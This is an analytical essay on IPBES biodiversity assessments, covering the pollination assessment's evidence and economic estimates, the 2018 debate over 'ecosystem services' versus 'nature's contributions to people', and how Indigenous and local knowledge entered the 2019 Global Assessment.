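Beekeepers had relevant evidence. In France they had compiled observations of damage to their hives, protested and gone to court, and an expert committee of scientists then identified risks that matched what several beekeepers had seen. Hill and colleagues credit this joint work with helping to bring about restrictions on neonicotinoids in the European Union. Beekeepers in the United States gathered similar evidence, but the Environmental Protection Agency dismissed it as anecdotal and would not restrict the chemicals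 without proof that they caused the harm. The Europeans were more willing than the Americans to risk banning a harmless product in order to avoid permitting a harmful one. The summary mentions the European restriction only as an example of what ILK and science can achieve together. Its paragraphs on whether neonicotinoids harm bees do not cite the beekeepers' chapter.

Both groups are stakeholders under IPBES's definition. A beekeeper who has lost hives may want a ban as much as a manufacturer wants to avoid one, so IPBES should treat both as interested parties. Industry scientists also know a great deal about toxicity tests. But a company may have a whole product line at stake, and it can pay a scientist for the time that an assessment takes, while few beekeepers can give up that much time unpaid. If IPBES applies the same entry rule to both groups, industry scientists will tend to become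 authors while beekeepers serve only as sources.

IPBES could accept evidence from everyone and still be stricter about who judges it. Anyone with a direct financial stake in a product could submit data and review drafts, but not write the section on whether that product is safe. This rule would have barred a Bayer employee, or a beekeeper who was suing Bayer, from writing the section on neonicotinoids, but both could still have written about other topics, such as the spread of bee parasites. IPBES would lose some expertise in drafting but not in review, which is where the worst faults were found, according to Arnold.

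### The 577 billion dollars

The assessment's best-known estimate is that pollinators contribute up to $577 billion a year to world crop production, the top of a range that starts at $235 billion (in 2015 dollars). Economists get such figures by multiplying the value of each crop by the share of the harvest that would fail without pollinators. If a country's almond crop were worth $100 million and 90 per cent of it would fail, pollinators would account for $90 million.

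Masood wrote in Scientific American that the report contained this figure and a chapter on economics, but that its summary left out most of the economic information. Sukhdev of WWF and other scientists wanted economic analysis to be more prominent.

The summary does not support the complaint as Masood put it. The range of $235 billion to $577 billion appears in the third key message, on the first page of text, and again later with a world map of the value that pollinators add per hectare. Potts and colleagues also estimated that, once prices had adjusted, producers and consumers of crops would lose $160 billion to $191 billion a year, with a further $207 billion to $497 billion lost in other markets, such as forestry and food processing. They warned that the data had many gaps and came mostly from rich countries, and recommended cost-benefit analysis as one aid to decisions about land.

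The critics had a better case that the summary gave economics too little weight. The economics chapter takes up 70 pages of the full report, yet only one of the 23 key messages contains a dollar figure, and the summary gives more space to heritage, identity and ILK. The summary also doesn't say what its recommended responses would cost. A finance minister could learn from it roughly what pollinators are worth, but not whether paying farmers to plant flower strips would be worth the money. IPBES's leaders defended the balance by arguing that more emphasis on such analysis would favour one branch of economics over other disciplines and neglect values that have no price. This dispute became much more heated in 2018.

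## The dispute of 2018 over ecosystem services and nature's contributions to people

In 2017, governments at the IPBES Plenary adopted "nature's contributions to people" (NCP) as the platform's main term for what people get from nature. It replaced the conceptual framework's "nature's benefits to people", which did not cover harmful effects.

The public dispute began on 19 January 2018, when *Science* published *Assessing nature's contributions to people* (Díaz, Pascual and colleagues, 2018), by thirty experts connected with IPBES. The paper explained the new term and presented it as an advance on ecosystem services, the concept included in IPBES's full name. Its authors included Robert Watson, who chaired IPBES and had co-chaired the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, and Larigauderie, the executive secretary, so readers could easily take the article for official policy.

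It was not obvious how big a change they intended. In the press release, *Not Just Commodities* (2018), published by the German research centre iDiv, Larigauderie called NCP an evolution of ecosystem services and a complement to them. But the article's closing section was headed "Nurturing a paradigm shift".

### Eighteen categories and two perspectives

Díaz and colleagues defined NCP as all the contributions, positive and negative, that living nature makes to people's quality of life. Whether a contribution is good or bad can depend on the circumstances. The same people may value carnivores for keeping down wild grazing animals and resent them for killing livestock.

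The article offered two ways of describing these contributions. The "generalising perspective", typical of the natural sciences and economics, applies one set of categories everywhere. IPBES uses 18 of them, in three groups:

- Regulating contributions change the conditions people live in or sustain other contributions. They cover habitats, pollination and seed dispersal, air quality, climate, ocean acidification, the amount and timing of fresh water, water quality, soils, protection from hazards, and the control of harmful organisms.
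- Material contributions are things that people take from nature and usually use up: energy, food and feed, materials, and medicinal and genetic resources.
- Non-material contributions affect people's minds and social lives. They cover learning and inspiration, physical and psychological experiences, and support for identities.

The eighteenth category, "maintenance of options", belongs to all three groups. It refers to nature's capacity to keep future possibilities open, for instance by preserving a drought-resistant plant that people do not yet eat.

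The groups overlap on purpose. Food is mainly a material contribution because people need calories, but it also has symbolic meaning. The Millennium Assessment had put cultural services in a separate category, whereas Díaz and colleagues argued that culture affects how people understand every contribution, including food and shelter. They covered harm less thoroughly. Blanco and colleagues (2019) pointed out that none of the 18 categories is a negative contribution, although the definition includes negative contributions.

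The "context-specific perspective" is typical of Indigenous and local knowledge, though not confined to it, and has no universal list of contributions. People may describe contributions in bundles that come from an activity such as fishing or a place such as a sacred forest. The accepted manuscript, then titled *An inclusive approach to assess nature's contributions to people*, compares the generalising perspective to a zoom lens, which shows one scene in more or less detail, and the context-specific perspective to a kaleidoscope, which produces a different image at each turn. Assessment authors may use either perspective or mix them.

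### One forest under both schemes

Suppose the people of a hill village gather mushrooms in the forest above their houses and drink from a stream that rises there. They never cut wood in one grove, because their ancestors live in it.

| What the forest provides | As ecosystem services | As NCP, in the generalising perspective |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | Provisioning service | Food and feed: material, with non-material aspects |
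| Clean drinking water | Provisioning service (the water) and regulating service (its filtering and flow) | Amount and timing of fresh water, and water quality: both regulating |
| Sacred grove | Cultural service | Support for identities: non-material |

Of the three rows, only water has moved to a different category. Moreira, Alves and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of Nature's Contributions to People*, quote the reason from the guide to a widely used classification of ecosystem services: ecosystems mainly alter the flow of water rather than create it. The other two rows have new names for much the same thing.

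The context-specific perspective would change more. The villagers might explain that the stream runs because nobody cuts the grove, and that the first mushrooms of the season belong to the ancestors. For them, the food, the water and the grove are part of one arrangement between the living and the dead. An assessment author could report this arrangement as a whole instead of dividing it among three rows.

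The example helps explain why the two camps argued about different things. Critics who compared the lists of categories saw ecosystem services under another name, while defenders of NCP were thinking of the freedom to depart from the list.

### Was the old concept too narrow?

Díaz and colleagues argued that work on ecosystem services had largely failed to engage the social sciences and Indigenous peoples. They said that nature's contributions to people (NCP) would make room for both, which would make IPBES's findings more legitimate and therefore more likely to influence policy. Their critics disputed each of these claims.

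"Assessing Nature's Contributions to People" argued that researchers had applied the Millennium Assessment's broad definition of ecosystem services too narrowly since 2005. Ecologists had methods for estimating how much of a service an ecosystem supplies, and economists had methods for pricing it, so research grew up around those methods. Work on cultural services that fitted neither method lagged behind. Scholars and communities with other outlooks then stayed away, which narrowed the field further. Some eventually began to oppose the whole approach because they feared that it would turn nature into a commodity.

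Leon Braat, editor-in-chief of the journal Ecosystem Services, replied within weeks in an editorial titled *Five reasons why the Science publication "Assessing nature's contributions to people" would not have been accepted in Ecosystem Services* (Braat, 2018). He wrote that his journal had published more than 650 papers between 2012 and 2017, and that over half of them dealt with social aspects and used social science methods. Four of the 216 references in the supplement to the Science article came from his journal. Since several of the article's authors had published there, he suspected that they had chosen to ignore the field's development.

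Braat's figures are good evidence that social scientists were not absent, though "social aspects" is a loose test and an editor is unlikely to be a neutral judge of his own journal. He had much less evidence on Indigenous knowledge, and described the number of papers about it as small but increasing.

*Ecosystem services are inclusive and deliver multiple values* (Maes, Burkhard and Geneletti, 2018) gave more specific examples from Europe, where researchers had produced most of the published work on ecosystem services. Social scientists had led OpenNESS, an EU-funded research project with 37 partners. The European Union's programme for mapping ecosystem services had included several kinds of value in its model as early as 2013. But Maes and his co-authors agreed that there was less evidence of Indigenous knowledge in regional assessments, and that more needed to be done.

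Díaz and colleagues had therefore overstated the exclusion of the social sciences, at least in Europe, but had a much better case about Indigenous knowledge. In a response that March, *There is more to Nature's Contributions to People than Ecosystem Services* (Díaz, Pascual and colleagues, 2018), they said they had never set out to review the literature. They agreed that ecosystem services had done much to show people why nature matters. In their view, ecosystem services were a subset of NCP, which allowed for more ideas about what exists, what counts as knowledge and how to study it.

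### Would a new name let more people in?

Díaz and colleagues cited IPBES's own work as evidence that NCP was already changing assessments. For the assessment of Europe and Central Asia, holders of local knowledge had described how predators kill livestock, scavengers clear away carcasses and dogs guard herds, interactions that earlier national assessments had not considered. For the pollination assessment, ILK holders had described practices of care, such as looking after places where pollinators nest. These did not fit easily into the 18 categories, but they supported the summary's advice to strengthen traditional governance and land tenure.

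Both examples show that local knowledge can add something to an assessment, but neither shows that the new term was responsible. ILK holders contributed to the pollination assessment, which came out about a year before IPBES began using the term NCP.

In March 2018 thirty researchers sent a reply to Science's website. In it, de Groot, Costanza and colleagues (2018) argued that "ecosystem services" had always meant the contributions of natural systems to human well-being, so it was a synonym of "nature's contributions to people". They thought the new term would confuse policymakers and cause "semantic paralysis" among scientists. They recommended using whichever term suited the audience, and did not ask IPBES to drop the new one.

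If the terms are synonyms, switching takes some effort and adds no content, but it may still reach more people, because two words with the same definition can put off different audiences. Maes and colleagues accepted that NCP could be welcome in countries where "ecosystem services" suggests western science. In The Conversation's *How can we communicate all that nature does for us* (2018), a conservation professor described the experience of a sister who worked in communications for a bird charity in Scotland. She found "ecosystem services" useful with British policymakers but said that it had never appealed to the public. The professor agreed with Braat that NCP was not a new concept and warned that conservationists who keep renaming their ideas may fail to learn from past mistakes.

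Dropping the older term also risked losing the attention of politicians. Watson told Masood, for the article in Scientific American, that ecologists had deliberately adopted economic language for the Millennium Assessment because politicians were familiar with it. Rudolf de Groot, the lead author of the reply to Science, doubted that talk of nature's contributions would stop the Trump administration from putting pipelines through nature reserves. Sebsebe Demissew, a botanist from Ethiopia and former member of IPBES's expert panel, said, however, that in many cultures a forest or river is part of the whole body, and asking its price is like asking the price of someone's kidney.

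Jasper Kenter of the University of York raised a more fundamental objection, that IPBES had kept the worst feature of the old term. Kenter (2018), in *Don't throw out the baby whilst keeping the bathwater*, argued that "nature's contributions to people" still describes nature and people as separate, with benefits flowing from one to the other. The term leaves out what people do for nature, such as the herding and coppicing on which many species in European landscapes depend. It also still presents nature as a means to human ends.

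Kenter considered the new term worse in one respect, because a contribution, unlike a service, doesn't imply that anybody needs or wants it. A multinational company could protect a piece of rainforest to make up for damage elsewhere and call the result a contribution, even if local people had never agreed to it and needed the forest managed differently. "Service" can also have non-market meanings, as in public service or religious duty.

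Kenter approved of most of IPBES's wider framework and criticised only the headline term. He suggested putting people's values at the centre, with services, gifts, rights and mutual obligations as different ways of expressing them. Following earlier work by the philosopher John O'Neill and colleagues, he wrote that people live from, in and with nature. IPBES's 2022 values assessment used similar wording.

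The context-specific perspective partly addresses this criticism because it has room for kinship and mutual obligation. But authors still have to report these under a heading about what people receive. The framework's diagram had a similar gap, with no arrow for what the fishing people gave back to their river. Researchers have since proposed a companion term, "people's contributions to nature". According to Moreira and colleagues, one of the proposals came from a study of an Indigenous community in Brazil.

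Kenter also dismissed the change of name as a product of politics. This is probably true, but the objection is weaker than it sounds, because IPBES needs the consent of governments, and Bolivia had rejected a framework built on ecosystem services in 2013. An intergovernmental body can reasonably avoid a term that some of its members find offensive, as long as it doesn't present the choice as a scientific discovery.

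As for legitimacy, Díaz and colleagues expected inclusive assessments to have more influence on policy. They added that treating different perspectives as equally useful made IPBES's procedures fairer, whatever the results. Braat correctly replied that they had cited no publication or policy document to show that NCP would work better in practice. Their prediction was plausible but untested. It also overlooked that a change meant to win one group's trust could lose another's, as was happening among ecosystem services researchers.

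Other researchers, including Garry Peterson of the Stockholm Resilience Centre, saw no need to choose between ecosystem services and NCP. Peterson and eight co-authors published an editorial calling for civility and pluralism, which the centre summarised in *A breeze of perspectives in a stormy debate* (2018). They liked NCP's emphasis on culture and future change, but thought "nature" was a poor substitute for "ecosystems" because most people live in cities or on farmland, which few would call nature. Like Kenter, they noted that the framework neglected how people affect what nature provides. They also thought it extreme to discredit assessments by hundreds of scientists because of a single article, and warned that polarisation tends to silence the less powerful.

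### The Bonn meeting and the fear of a split

Braat had ended his editorial by advising readers to forget the Science article quickly and to check the quality of IPBES's coming reports. This was close to a public vote of no confidence in IPBES, which was about to release four regional assessments and was preparing its first global one. Watson worried that policymakers would stop listening once they saw scientists squabbling.

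In the first week of June 2018 he convened a meeting in Bonn to seek support for the NCP approach. Of the 129 member governments, 49 (38 per cent) attended, and according to Watson they supported the move away from ecosystem services. The meeting was weak evidence of a worldwide consensus, although the absent governments did not necessarily object and the Plenary had already accepted the term NCP in 2017.

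The Ecosystem Services Partnership, a network of some 3,000 researchers and practitioners that de Groot chaired, was not at the meeting. "We were not invited to any meetings," he told Masood. Watson replied that only representatives of member governments could attend. But Masood described the meeting as one of IPBES's scientists and government representatives. If so, researchers who favoured the new term could speak to governments in person, while its best-organised critics could not. The partnership had no right to a seat, but IPBES was promoting the new concept as more inclusive and would have lost little by hearing from those who felt left out.

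De Groot said that members of his network felt they were being banned. Díaz replied that there was "absolutely no ban" on ecosystem services and that IPBES did not plan to abolish, erase or replace the concept. She added that researchers who used it, or who wanted more economics in assessments, had to be willing to work with people who disagreed with those approaches.

Her denial was correct in that authors could still use research on ecosystem services and even the term itself. But the Science article had said that the need for inclusiveness "required IPBES to move to using NCP". A researcher who had spent years on ecosystem services could fairly conclude that the term had been demoted, though not banned.

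Masood's report, first published in Nature on 22 August 2018, described a divided research community. In it, Watson insisted that IPBES must not split academics or governments under any circumstances. Maria Ivanova, a scholar of environmental governance, advised IPBES's leaders to offer to make peace with their critics instead of exchanging letters in journals.

The letters that followed were friendly. IPBES's *Correspondence in "Nature" about Ecosystem Services and Nature's Contributions to People* (2018) lists four, including one from Watson and one that de Groot signed with Sukhdev and Mark Gough of the Natural Capital Coalition. The joint letter, quoted in an Ecosystem Services Partnership post, called the community "undivided" in its knowledge that people depend on nature. The partnership also announced that its European conference in October would host an IPBES session. Bernardo Strassburg,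 who had worked on IPBES's guide to values, called the two approaches "mutually reinforcing" in a letter posted by his university, PUC-Rio.

The signatories had an interest in playing down the quarrel. De Groot had complained to Masood of "too much confusion and negative energy" only weeks earlier. Still, the reconciliation seems to have been more than public relations, because Watson and de Groot later wrote a paper together about why researchers preferred one term or the other.

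### How researchers and governments have used the two terms

*Ecosystem services or nature's contributions?* (Pires, Padgurschi and colleagues, 2020) drew on a questionnaire answered by 150 people at the partnership's 2018 conference for Latin America and the Caribbean. Researchers who used quantitative methods mostly preferred "ecosystem services", those who used qualitative methods preferred "nature's contributions to people", and a considerable share used both. Attendees probably favoured the older term more than Latin American researchers in general did.

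The split by method matters for coherence. If researchers who measure things write about services and those who conduct interviews write about contributions, an assessment author who searches for only one term will miss much of the other group's work. Díaz and colleagues had hoped that NCP would bring the two groups together.

Kadykalo and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling 'ecosystem services' and 'nature's contributions to people'*, identified eleven claims about what was new in NCP and examined each. According to Moreira and colleagues, Kadykalo and colleagues regarded NCP as a broader concept that extended ecosystem services. Díaz and colleagues had said something similar in their reply.

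Moreira and colleagues also measured the new term's spread by searching a large database for papers with the phrase "Nature's Contributions to People" in the title, abstract or keywords. They found 355 up to December 2023. The number rose from 19 in 2018 to 88 in 2021, then levelled off at 81 and 84 in the next two years. Of the 355 papers, 230 only mentioned NCP or IPBES's framework, and just 77 met the reviewers' criteria for applying the framework.

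Ecosystem services has a far larger literature than nature's contributions to people. The review *Towards decision-relevant ecosystem service science* puts the total at well over 10,000 papers in the 15 years after the Millennium Assessment, or more than 650 a year on average. The two counts use different methods, but that can't explain such a large gap.

Adoption has also been uneven. Europe accounted for 20 of the 50 local, regional and national case studies that Moreira and colleagues examined, more than any other continent, although the argument for the new term rested largely on views from outside Europe. In South Korea, Son (2025) found that few researchers had taken up NCP and that they translated it inconsistently.

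Moreira and colleagues named eleven studies that started from NCP but also used the language or categories of ecosystem services. Combining the two is often workable because the Common International Classification of Ecosystem Services includes a table that matches its classes to every IPBES category except the regulation of ocean acidification. Researchers can therefore convert most results from one scheme to the other.

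Studies are harder to compare where users have found the new categories unsuitable. One team preferred the older scheme because NCP had no category for the supply of water. Another kept NCP and added a water category. A third found that the older scheme distinguished better among non-material contributions in a quantitative study. The 18 categories also leave out wind, solar power and other benefits that do not depend on living things. Moreira and colleagues concluded that a study of everything an ecosystem provides might do best to combine the two schemes. The introduction of NCP has modestly reduced coherence, mainly for people who want to compare studies.

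Governments also combined the terms in December 2022, when they adopted the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework* (2022), a set of goals and targets for protecting nature. Its opening paragraph includes the phrase about living well in balance and harmony with Mother Earth that Bolivia had brought to IPBES. Goal B, as listed by the UN Biodiversity Lab, calls for valuing, maintaining and enhancing "nature's contributions to people, including ecosystem functions and services". This wording keeps both terms and includes the older one within the newer, as Díaz and colleagues had proposed in 2018.

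Governments have promised to enhance nature's contributions to people, but they will measure their progress largely in ecosystem services. The headline indicator for this goal is called "Services provided by ecosystems", and the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity have asked every member country to use such indicators in its national reports. The UN Statistics Division's *Compilation Guidelines for GBF Headline Indicator B.1* (2026), an advanced draft based on the UN's system of environmental and economic accounts, gives instructions for compiling it. The hill village's mushrooms and water could enter such accounts fairly easily, while its grove would appear, if at all, as a cultural service.

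## Indigenous and local knowledge in the Global Assessment, 2016 to 2019

The Global Assessment was IPBES's first report on the state of nature worldwide. Governments settled its scope in 2016 and approved its summary in May 2019. Its six chapters cover about the past fifty years and the period to 2050. The opening chapter, *Assessing a planet in transformation* (Brondízio, Díaz and colleagues, 2019), described systematic attention to indigenous and local knowledge (ILK) across all the chapters as a hallmark of the assessment. The pollination assessment had kept most of its ILK in one chapter.

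The authors also had a full set of rules, which the pollination team had lacked. In March 2017 the Plenary adopted IPBES's *Approach to recognizing and working with indigenous and local knowledge* (2017), which covers who should take part, what counts as a source and when to consult communities.

### The rules of 2017

The rules distinguish three groups. ILK holders have knowledge from their own people or community. ILK experts also come from such a community but have broader knowledge of ILK and the issues around it. Experts on ILK have this broader knowledge but need not belong to such a community. A Sámi herder who knows her family's pastures is an ILK holder, and she is also an ILK expert if she has studied how mining affects herding peoples across the Arctic. A Parisian anthropologist who has worked with herders for thirty years is an expert on ILK.

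IPBES requires "appropriate representation" of both kinds of expert on author teams but sets no minimum for either. A chapter team can therefore have plenty of ILK expertise without including anyone from an Indigenous people or local community. The rules also leave open who counts as Indigenous or local, because the answer varies by region. *The use of multiple evidence base methods to enrich climate change research* (Heatta, Hausner and Utsi, 2025) explains that some scholars object to the joint term "Indigenous and local knowledge". They want a separate definition of Indigenous knowledge, because Indigenous peoples descend from those who lived in a place before another group colonised it.

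Free, prior and informed consent means that people agree without pressure, before the work starts and knowing what it involves. They can also refuse. IPBES undertook to seek such consent "as appropriate", and to avoid activities that would prejudice the internationally recognised rights of Indigenous peoples. Hill, Adem and colleagues, in *Working with indigenous, local and scientific knowledge in assessments of nature*, point to a research project on the coast of Canada in which communities had the right to decline. The project produced richer ideas and interpretations as a result, in their account. (Rosemary Hill had also led the pollination assessment's chapter on ILK.)

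Consent is easiest to arrange at a workshop, where participants can ask how their words will be used, and much harder to arrange for knowledge already recorded in the literature. A village may have let an anthropologist record its hunting calendar in 1985 without imagining that a global assessment would use it. IPBES's *ILK considerations* (2022) requires all authors who work with ILK to follow consent procedures and the CARE principles for Indigenous data (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics).

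Each assessment has a liaison group, made up of the ILK experts and experts on ILK from its various chapters. Its members draw up the questions about Indigenous peoples and local communities, synthesise the evidence and check that the report reflects different knowledge systems. People outside the author team can contribute through the participatory mechanism, a set of consultations and workshops built around a website. The plan for the website included a register of people and networks, a searchable list of experts and a library of sources. Anyone who wanted to take part had to register, which is difficult for a herder with no internet connection. IPBES had not yet launched the website when Hill and colleagues wrote their article in 2019.

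The rules divide work on an assessment into four phases:

- Framing: ILK experts and community representatives help to define the problem and the questions while governments are still deciding the scope.
- Synthesis: authors gather and combine ILK from literature, maps and data, and from songs, rituals, dances and artworks, provided that someone has recorded them in a form that others can consult and cite.
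- Review: communities comment on the drafts.
- Return: IPBES shares the results with communities after the assessment ends.

The first phase came too late for the Global Assessment because governments had approved the assessment's scope a year before they adopted the rules. IPBES's own task force on ILK later confirmed in *Review of the inclusion of Indigenous and local knowledge in IPBES functions* (Athayde, Cariño and colleagues, 2023) that no dialogue with communities had taken place at that stage. Communities could influence how authors answered the assessment's five main questions but had no say in choosing them.

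### Two kinds of evidence side by side

The rules draw heavily on the multiple evidence base, the method that the drafters of the conceptual framework had turned to for cases where knowledge systems disagree. Tengö, Brondizio and colleagues (2014) described it with IPBES in mind in *Connecting Diverse Knowledge Systems for Enhanced Ecosystem Governance*. They contrasted it with integration, in which people take a piece of one knowledge system and test it by the standards of another. For example, researchers tested traditional fishing poisons in the laboratory to see whether they could control invasive fish. Tengö and colleagues accepted that such testing can be respectful and even empowering. But an assessment that requires scientific testing will lose valid knowledge that does not suit a laboratory.

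Their alternative has three stages. Scientists and knowledge holders first agree on the problem and on what each side wants from the work. Each side then contributes knowledge it has checked by its own methods, and together they build what Tengö and colleagues call an "enriched picture". Finally, they analyse this picture jointly and identify what they still need to find out. Tengö, Hill and colleagues (2017), in *Weaving knowledge systems in IPBES, CBD and beyond*, later divided the work into five tasks: mobilise, translate, negotiate, synthesise and apply. In translation, each side makes its contribution understandable to the other. *Creating Synergies between Citizen Science and Indigenous and Local Knowledge* describes negotiation as working out together where the contributions overlap, agree or diverge.

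ILK has its own methods for checking claims. Hill and colleagues describe cocoa farmers in Cameroon who could no longer get or afford commercial pesticides, so they developed alternatives, tried them out and shared what worked. They could judge the results without a laboratory by seeing whether pests were still eating the cocoa. The most successful alternative used hemp, a prohibited plant. At a workshop in Guna territory in Panama, participants from several knowledge systems listed other methods, including experiments, review by recognised experts within the community, and collective procedures for cross-examining a claim.

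Different knowledge systems are easiest to combine when they agree. In British Columbia, a researcher interviewed fishery scientists, fishery managers and local fishers about how fish behave and where they gather, then compared the answers with published research. The fishers gave the most detailed observations, though they were generally reluctant to interpret them. None of the sources contradicted another. Tengö and colleagues argue that such agreement justifies greater confidence, which is right as long as the sources are independent. Fishers and managers on the same coast talk to each other, so some of their agreement may come from a shared belief. In a Guatemalan case that Hill and colleagues cite, Mayan Q'anjob'al people who hunt birds and dragonflies during migration knew when the migration peaked. Scientists used this knowledge to time their surveys but did their own counting, which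 confirmed dramatic declines.

Disagreement is harder to handle. In an invented example, government biologists fly over a caribou herd's calving ground every June, and their count falls from 40,000 animals to 20,000 in ten years. Hunters in a village on the winter range report as many caribou as ever. Under the multiple evidence base, each group checks its own evidence, whereas simply testing the hunters' claim against the aerial count would lead the biologists to reject it. The biologists check their survey for bad weather, missed areas and changes of observer. The hunters compare accounts among families and ask the elders who remember earlier low years. Both accounts may hold up under these checks.

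The two groups then look for explanations that would make both accounts true. Perhaps part of the herd now calves outside the survey area, or perhaps the herd has halved but the remaining animals crowd onto the good pasture near the village. The biologists can test the first idea by flying over a wider area, and hunters from more distant villages can help test the second by reporting whether caribou have disappeared there. If the accounts still conflict, Tengö and colleagues would want the assessment to report the conflict openly, since some knowledge will remain incompatible.

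This is sensible, but a government that has to set a hunting quota this autumn cannot use the method to decide which risk to take. Tengö and colleagues also warn that a dispute over evidence may really be a dispute over policy. The hunters might readily accept the lower count if it did not threaten their right to hunt.

None of the seven studies that Tengö and colleagues tabulated contains a direct clash between a survey and local observers. The closest is from the Amazon estuary, where outsiders had long regarded small farmers as backward people who merely gathered what the forest offered. Years of collaboration, including satellite images and household surveys, showed that the farmers had greatly increased production of açaí, a palm fruit, without clearing the forest. The local account was more accurate than the established view. Advocates of the method have offered much less evidence on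 how it handles cases that end less well.

### Confidence labels

The pollination assessment used four confidence labels. A finding is "well established" if there is a lot of evidence and it agrees, and "established but incomplete" if the evidence agrees but there is little of it. It is "unresolved" if several independent studies disagree, and "inconclusive" if the evidence is too limited to support a conclusion. Under the 2017 rules, authors are to use the same labels when they synthesise ILK, and also to describe the different understandings that come from different ways of knowing.

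The labels are straightforward to apply to the caribou survey. Ten years of repeated counts might make it well established that fewer caribou calve in the surveyed area. The hunters' report is harder to label because the labels depend on the number of studies, and an author may have only one document from the village, a four-page workshop report that summarizes what forty people saw over fifty winters. Counting the report as a single source would understate this evidence, but the hunters have been comparing notes all their lives, so their accounts can't be counted as forty independent sources.

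The quality of ILK is also hard to assess. Reviewers conventionally ask whether a study had a control group or has been repeated. *Environmental evidence in action* notes that judging the validity of ILK is an entirely different exercise, and that recent systematic reviews had not worked out how to combine the two fully. Even checking whether accounts agree can mislead. If people in one valley report more caribou and people in the next report fewer, both may be right, and it would be wrong to label the findings "unresolved".

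Authors can avoid some of this by labelling narrower claims. They could give fairly high ratings to both "fewer caribou calve in the surveyed area" and "hunters near the village meet as many caribou as before". Only the claim that the whole herd has shrunk would be unresolved. Readers could then see from the labels where the disagreement lies. But authors still have to decide whether the village's own checks were good enough, and the 2017 rules include no method for doing so.

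### How the authors gathered the knowledge

The Global Assessment was the first IPBES assessment to have a liaison group for Indigenous and local knowledge (ILK) and a public call for contributions, according to Athayde and colleagues. It was also the first for which IPBES produced materials for Indigenous peoples and local communities. The liaison group brought together authors from different chapters, which helped spread ILK through the report because a chapter team with a member in the group could not easily leave the subject to others.

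The authors reviewed published literature and submissions from the call. Much ILK is recorded in languages other than English, and some is unwritten, so both sources covered only part of what people know. The authors also struggled to use the submissions they received. Athayde and colleagues reported that chapter teams often had too few people working on ILK to process them systematically.

Athayde and colleagues counted one dialogue workshop for the assessment. They counted only workshops that IPBES had organised specifically for it and that lasted at least a day. People can raise useful points in shorter meetings, but they have little time to read a draft, consult others at home and come back with a considered answer.

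A full workshop also suits people who would never fill in a review form. A herder can object to a sentence by talking, and someone else can enter the objection in the English-language form that IPBES requires. In the survey by Athayde and colleagues, authors rated dialogue workshops the highest of any method for working with ILK. They rated the call for contributions only "somewhat" effective.

### Where ILK changed the findings

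The chapter on nature includes what Brondízio and colleagues call the first global synthesis of local indicators of change used by Indigenous peoples and local communities. An indicator might be how far people have to walk to find a medicinal plant, or how fat the game is in autumn. According to the summary for policymakers, 72 per cent of these indicators showed deterioration in the parts of nature important to local people.

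The use of local indicators was an advance on the pollination assessment, which had hardly used ILK to establish trends. These indicators showed trends in the same direction as the scientific ones, and they covered things that ecologists seldom measure. They also made ILK part of the argument about whether nature is declining, on which much of the rest of the report depends.

The 72 per cent is a share of indicators, not of species, land or communities. Researchers did not choose the places at random, and they may be more likely to visit communities that are in trouble. People may also be quicker to mention a plant that has vanished than one that still grows where it always did. The figure is good evidence that many communities are seeing losses, but it does not measure the proportion of the world's nature in decline.

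ILK also contributed substantially to the findings on management. According to the summary, Indigenous peoples traditionally own, manage, use or occupy at least a quarter of the world's land, and nature is generally declining more slowly there than elsewhere. This is among the assessment's most important statements about Indigenous peoples, but a researcher could reach it without their knowledge, by laying a map of Indigenous lands over satellite data. Local knowledge is needed to explain what people do on that land and why it works.

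The same distinction applies to the task force's count of sentences in the summaries. Athayde and colleagues found 28 sentences specifically about ILK or about Indigenous peoples and local communities in the pollination summary, and 70 in that of the Global Assessment. The second summary was almost twice as long, so the rate rose less sharply, from about 2.2 to 2.9 sentences per thousand words. It reached 5.5 in the 2022 assessment of the sustainable use of wild species. These counts measure attention, but not how many of the sentences are based on what knowledge holders said.

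ILK barely entered the global scenarios, the projections of what may happen to nature under different policies. Modellers need numbers that cover the whole planet, such as crop yields and rates of forest loss, and a village's account of the future it wants is not in that form. The summary acknowledged that existing scenarios lacked the views, knowledge and rights of Indigenous peoples and local communities. The outline in the report's opening chapter lists these groups under the chapters on past trends and progress towards international goals, but not under the one on plausible futures. When the task force surveyed authors from the Global Assessment and the two 2022 assessments, five of the 14 who answered the question on scenarios said they did not know how well their assessment had covered ILK.

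The assessment also drew on little Indigenous and local knowledge about climate regulation. People notice when the rains come late or a forest no longer cools the village, but they cannot see peat storing carbon. The category comes from science, and the evidence for it comes almost entirely from instruments. The thin coverage in the scenarios is more of a failure, because communities certainly have views about their own future. IPBES has since tried to collect some of these views. Its *Report of the Indigenous and local knowledge dialogue workshop* (2025) records four days of discussion about scenarios, held in Subic Bay, in the Philippines, in May 2025.

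### From one valley to the whole planet

IPBES works at regional and global scales, while most ILK concerns particular places. The drafters of the 2017 rules called this a major challenge with two parts. Authors have to combine knowledge from many communities, and they have to draw global conclusions from local knowledge without losing the approval of the people it came from.

ILK can be large in scale, sometimes larger than the scientific studies of the same subject. Hill and colleagues mention Aboriginal "dreaming tracks" that cross Australia, and knowledge of animals that migrate through the Americas. Tengö and colleagues reported in 2014 that scientific studies of reindeer grazing in northern Sweden dealt with small areas over short periods, while the herders understood whole landscapes over much longer ones. Still, no community claims to know the state of the world's wetlands, which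 a global assessment has to cover.

Indicators are the usual solution. Authors can add up the results if every community reports the same five things, but some communities will then be reporting on things that don't matter to them. Letting each community choose its own indicators makes the results more meaningful locally but harder to compare. The Global Assessment let the indicators differ and compared only their direction, up or down. This preserved some local meaning but lost nearly all the detail. For example, a walk that has grown from one hour to two and a fish that has disappeared would each count as one decline.

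Tengö and colleagues suggested a middle layer. Researchers assessing traditional farmed and coastal landscapes in Japan had first compiled knowledge within regional clusters and then compared the clusters. A global assessment could do the same, so that people who know the region would consider a claim before it went into a summary. This would require many more meetings, though, and IPBES held one full workshop for the entire Global Assessment.

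### Knowledge at second hand

Most of the ILK in the Global Assessment came from published studies, many of them written by outsiders. Brondízio and colleagues explain that the assessment did no primary research and relied on information already in the public domain. An assessment author who wanted to know what a forest people thought about fire therefore usually read an anthropologist's account. Heatta and colleagues describe much research of this type as extractive, meaning that scientists pick out the observations that answer their own questions, and communities have little say in the design or interpretation.

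Assessment authors add a second layer of interpretation when they read these studies. Respondents told Athayde and colleagues that authors from outside the communities often interpret ILK "through a scientific lens", which limits what it can convey. Authors who tried other methods had to justify them to colleagues, and this extra work may discourage Indigenous people and members of local communities from joining. Travel costs also deter them. IPBES does not cover these costs for experts from the UN's group of western European and other countries, so a Sámi expert from Norway or a Māori expert from New Zealand must find the money elsewhere.

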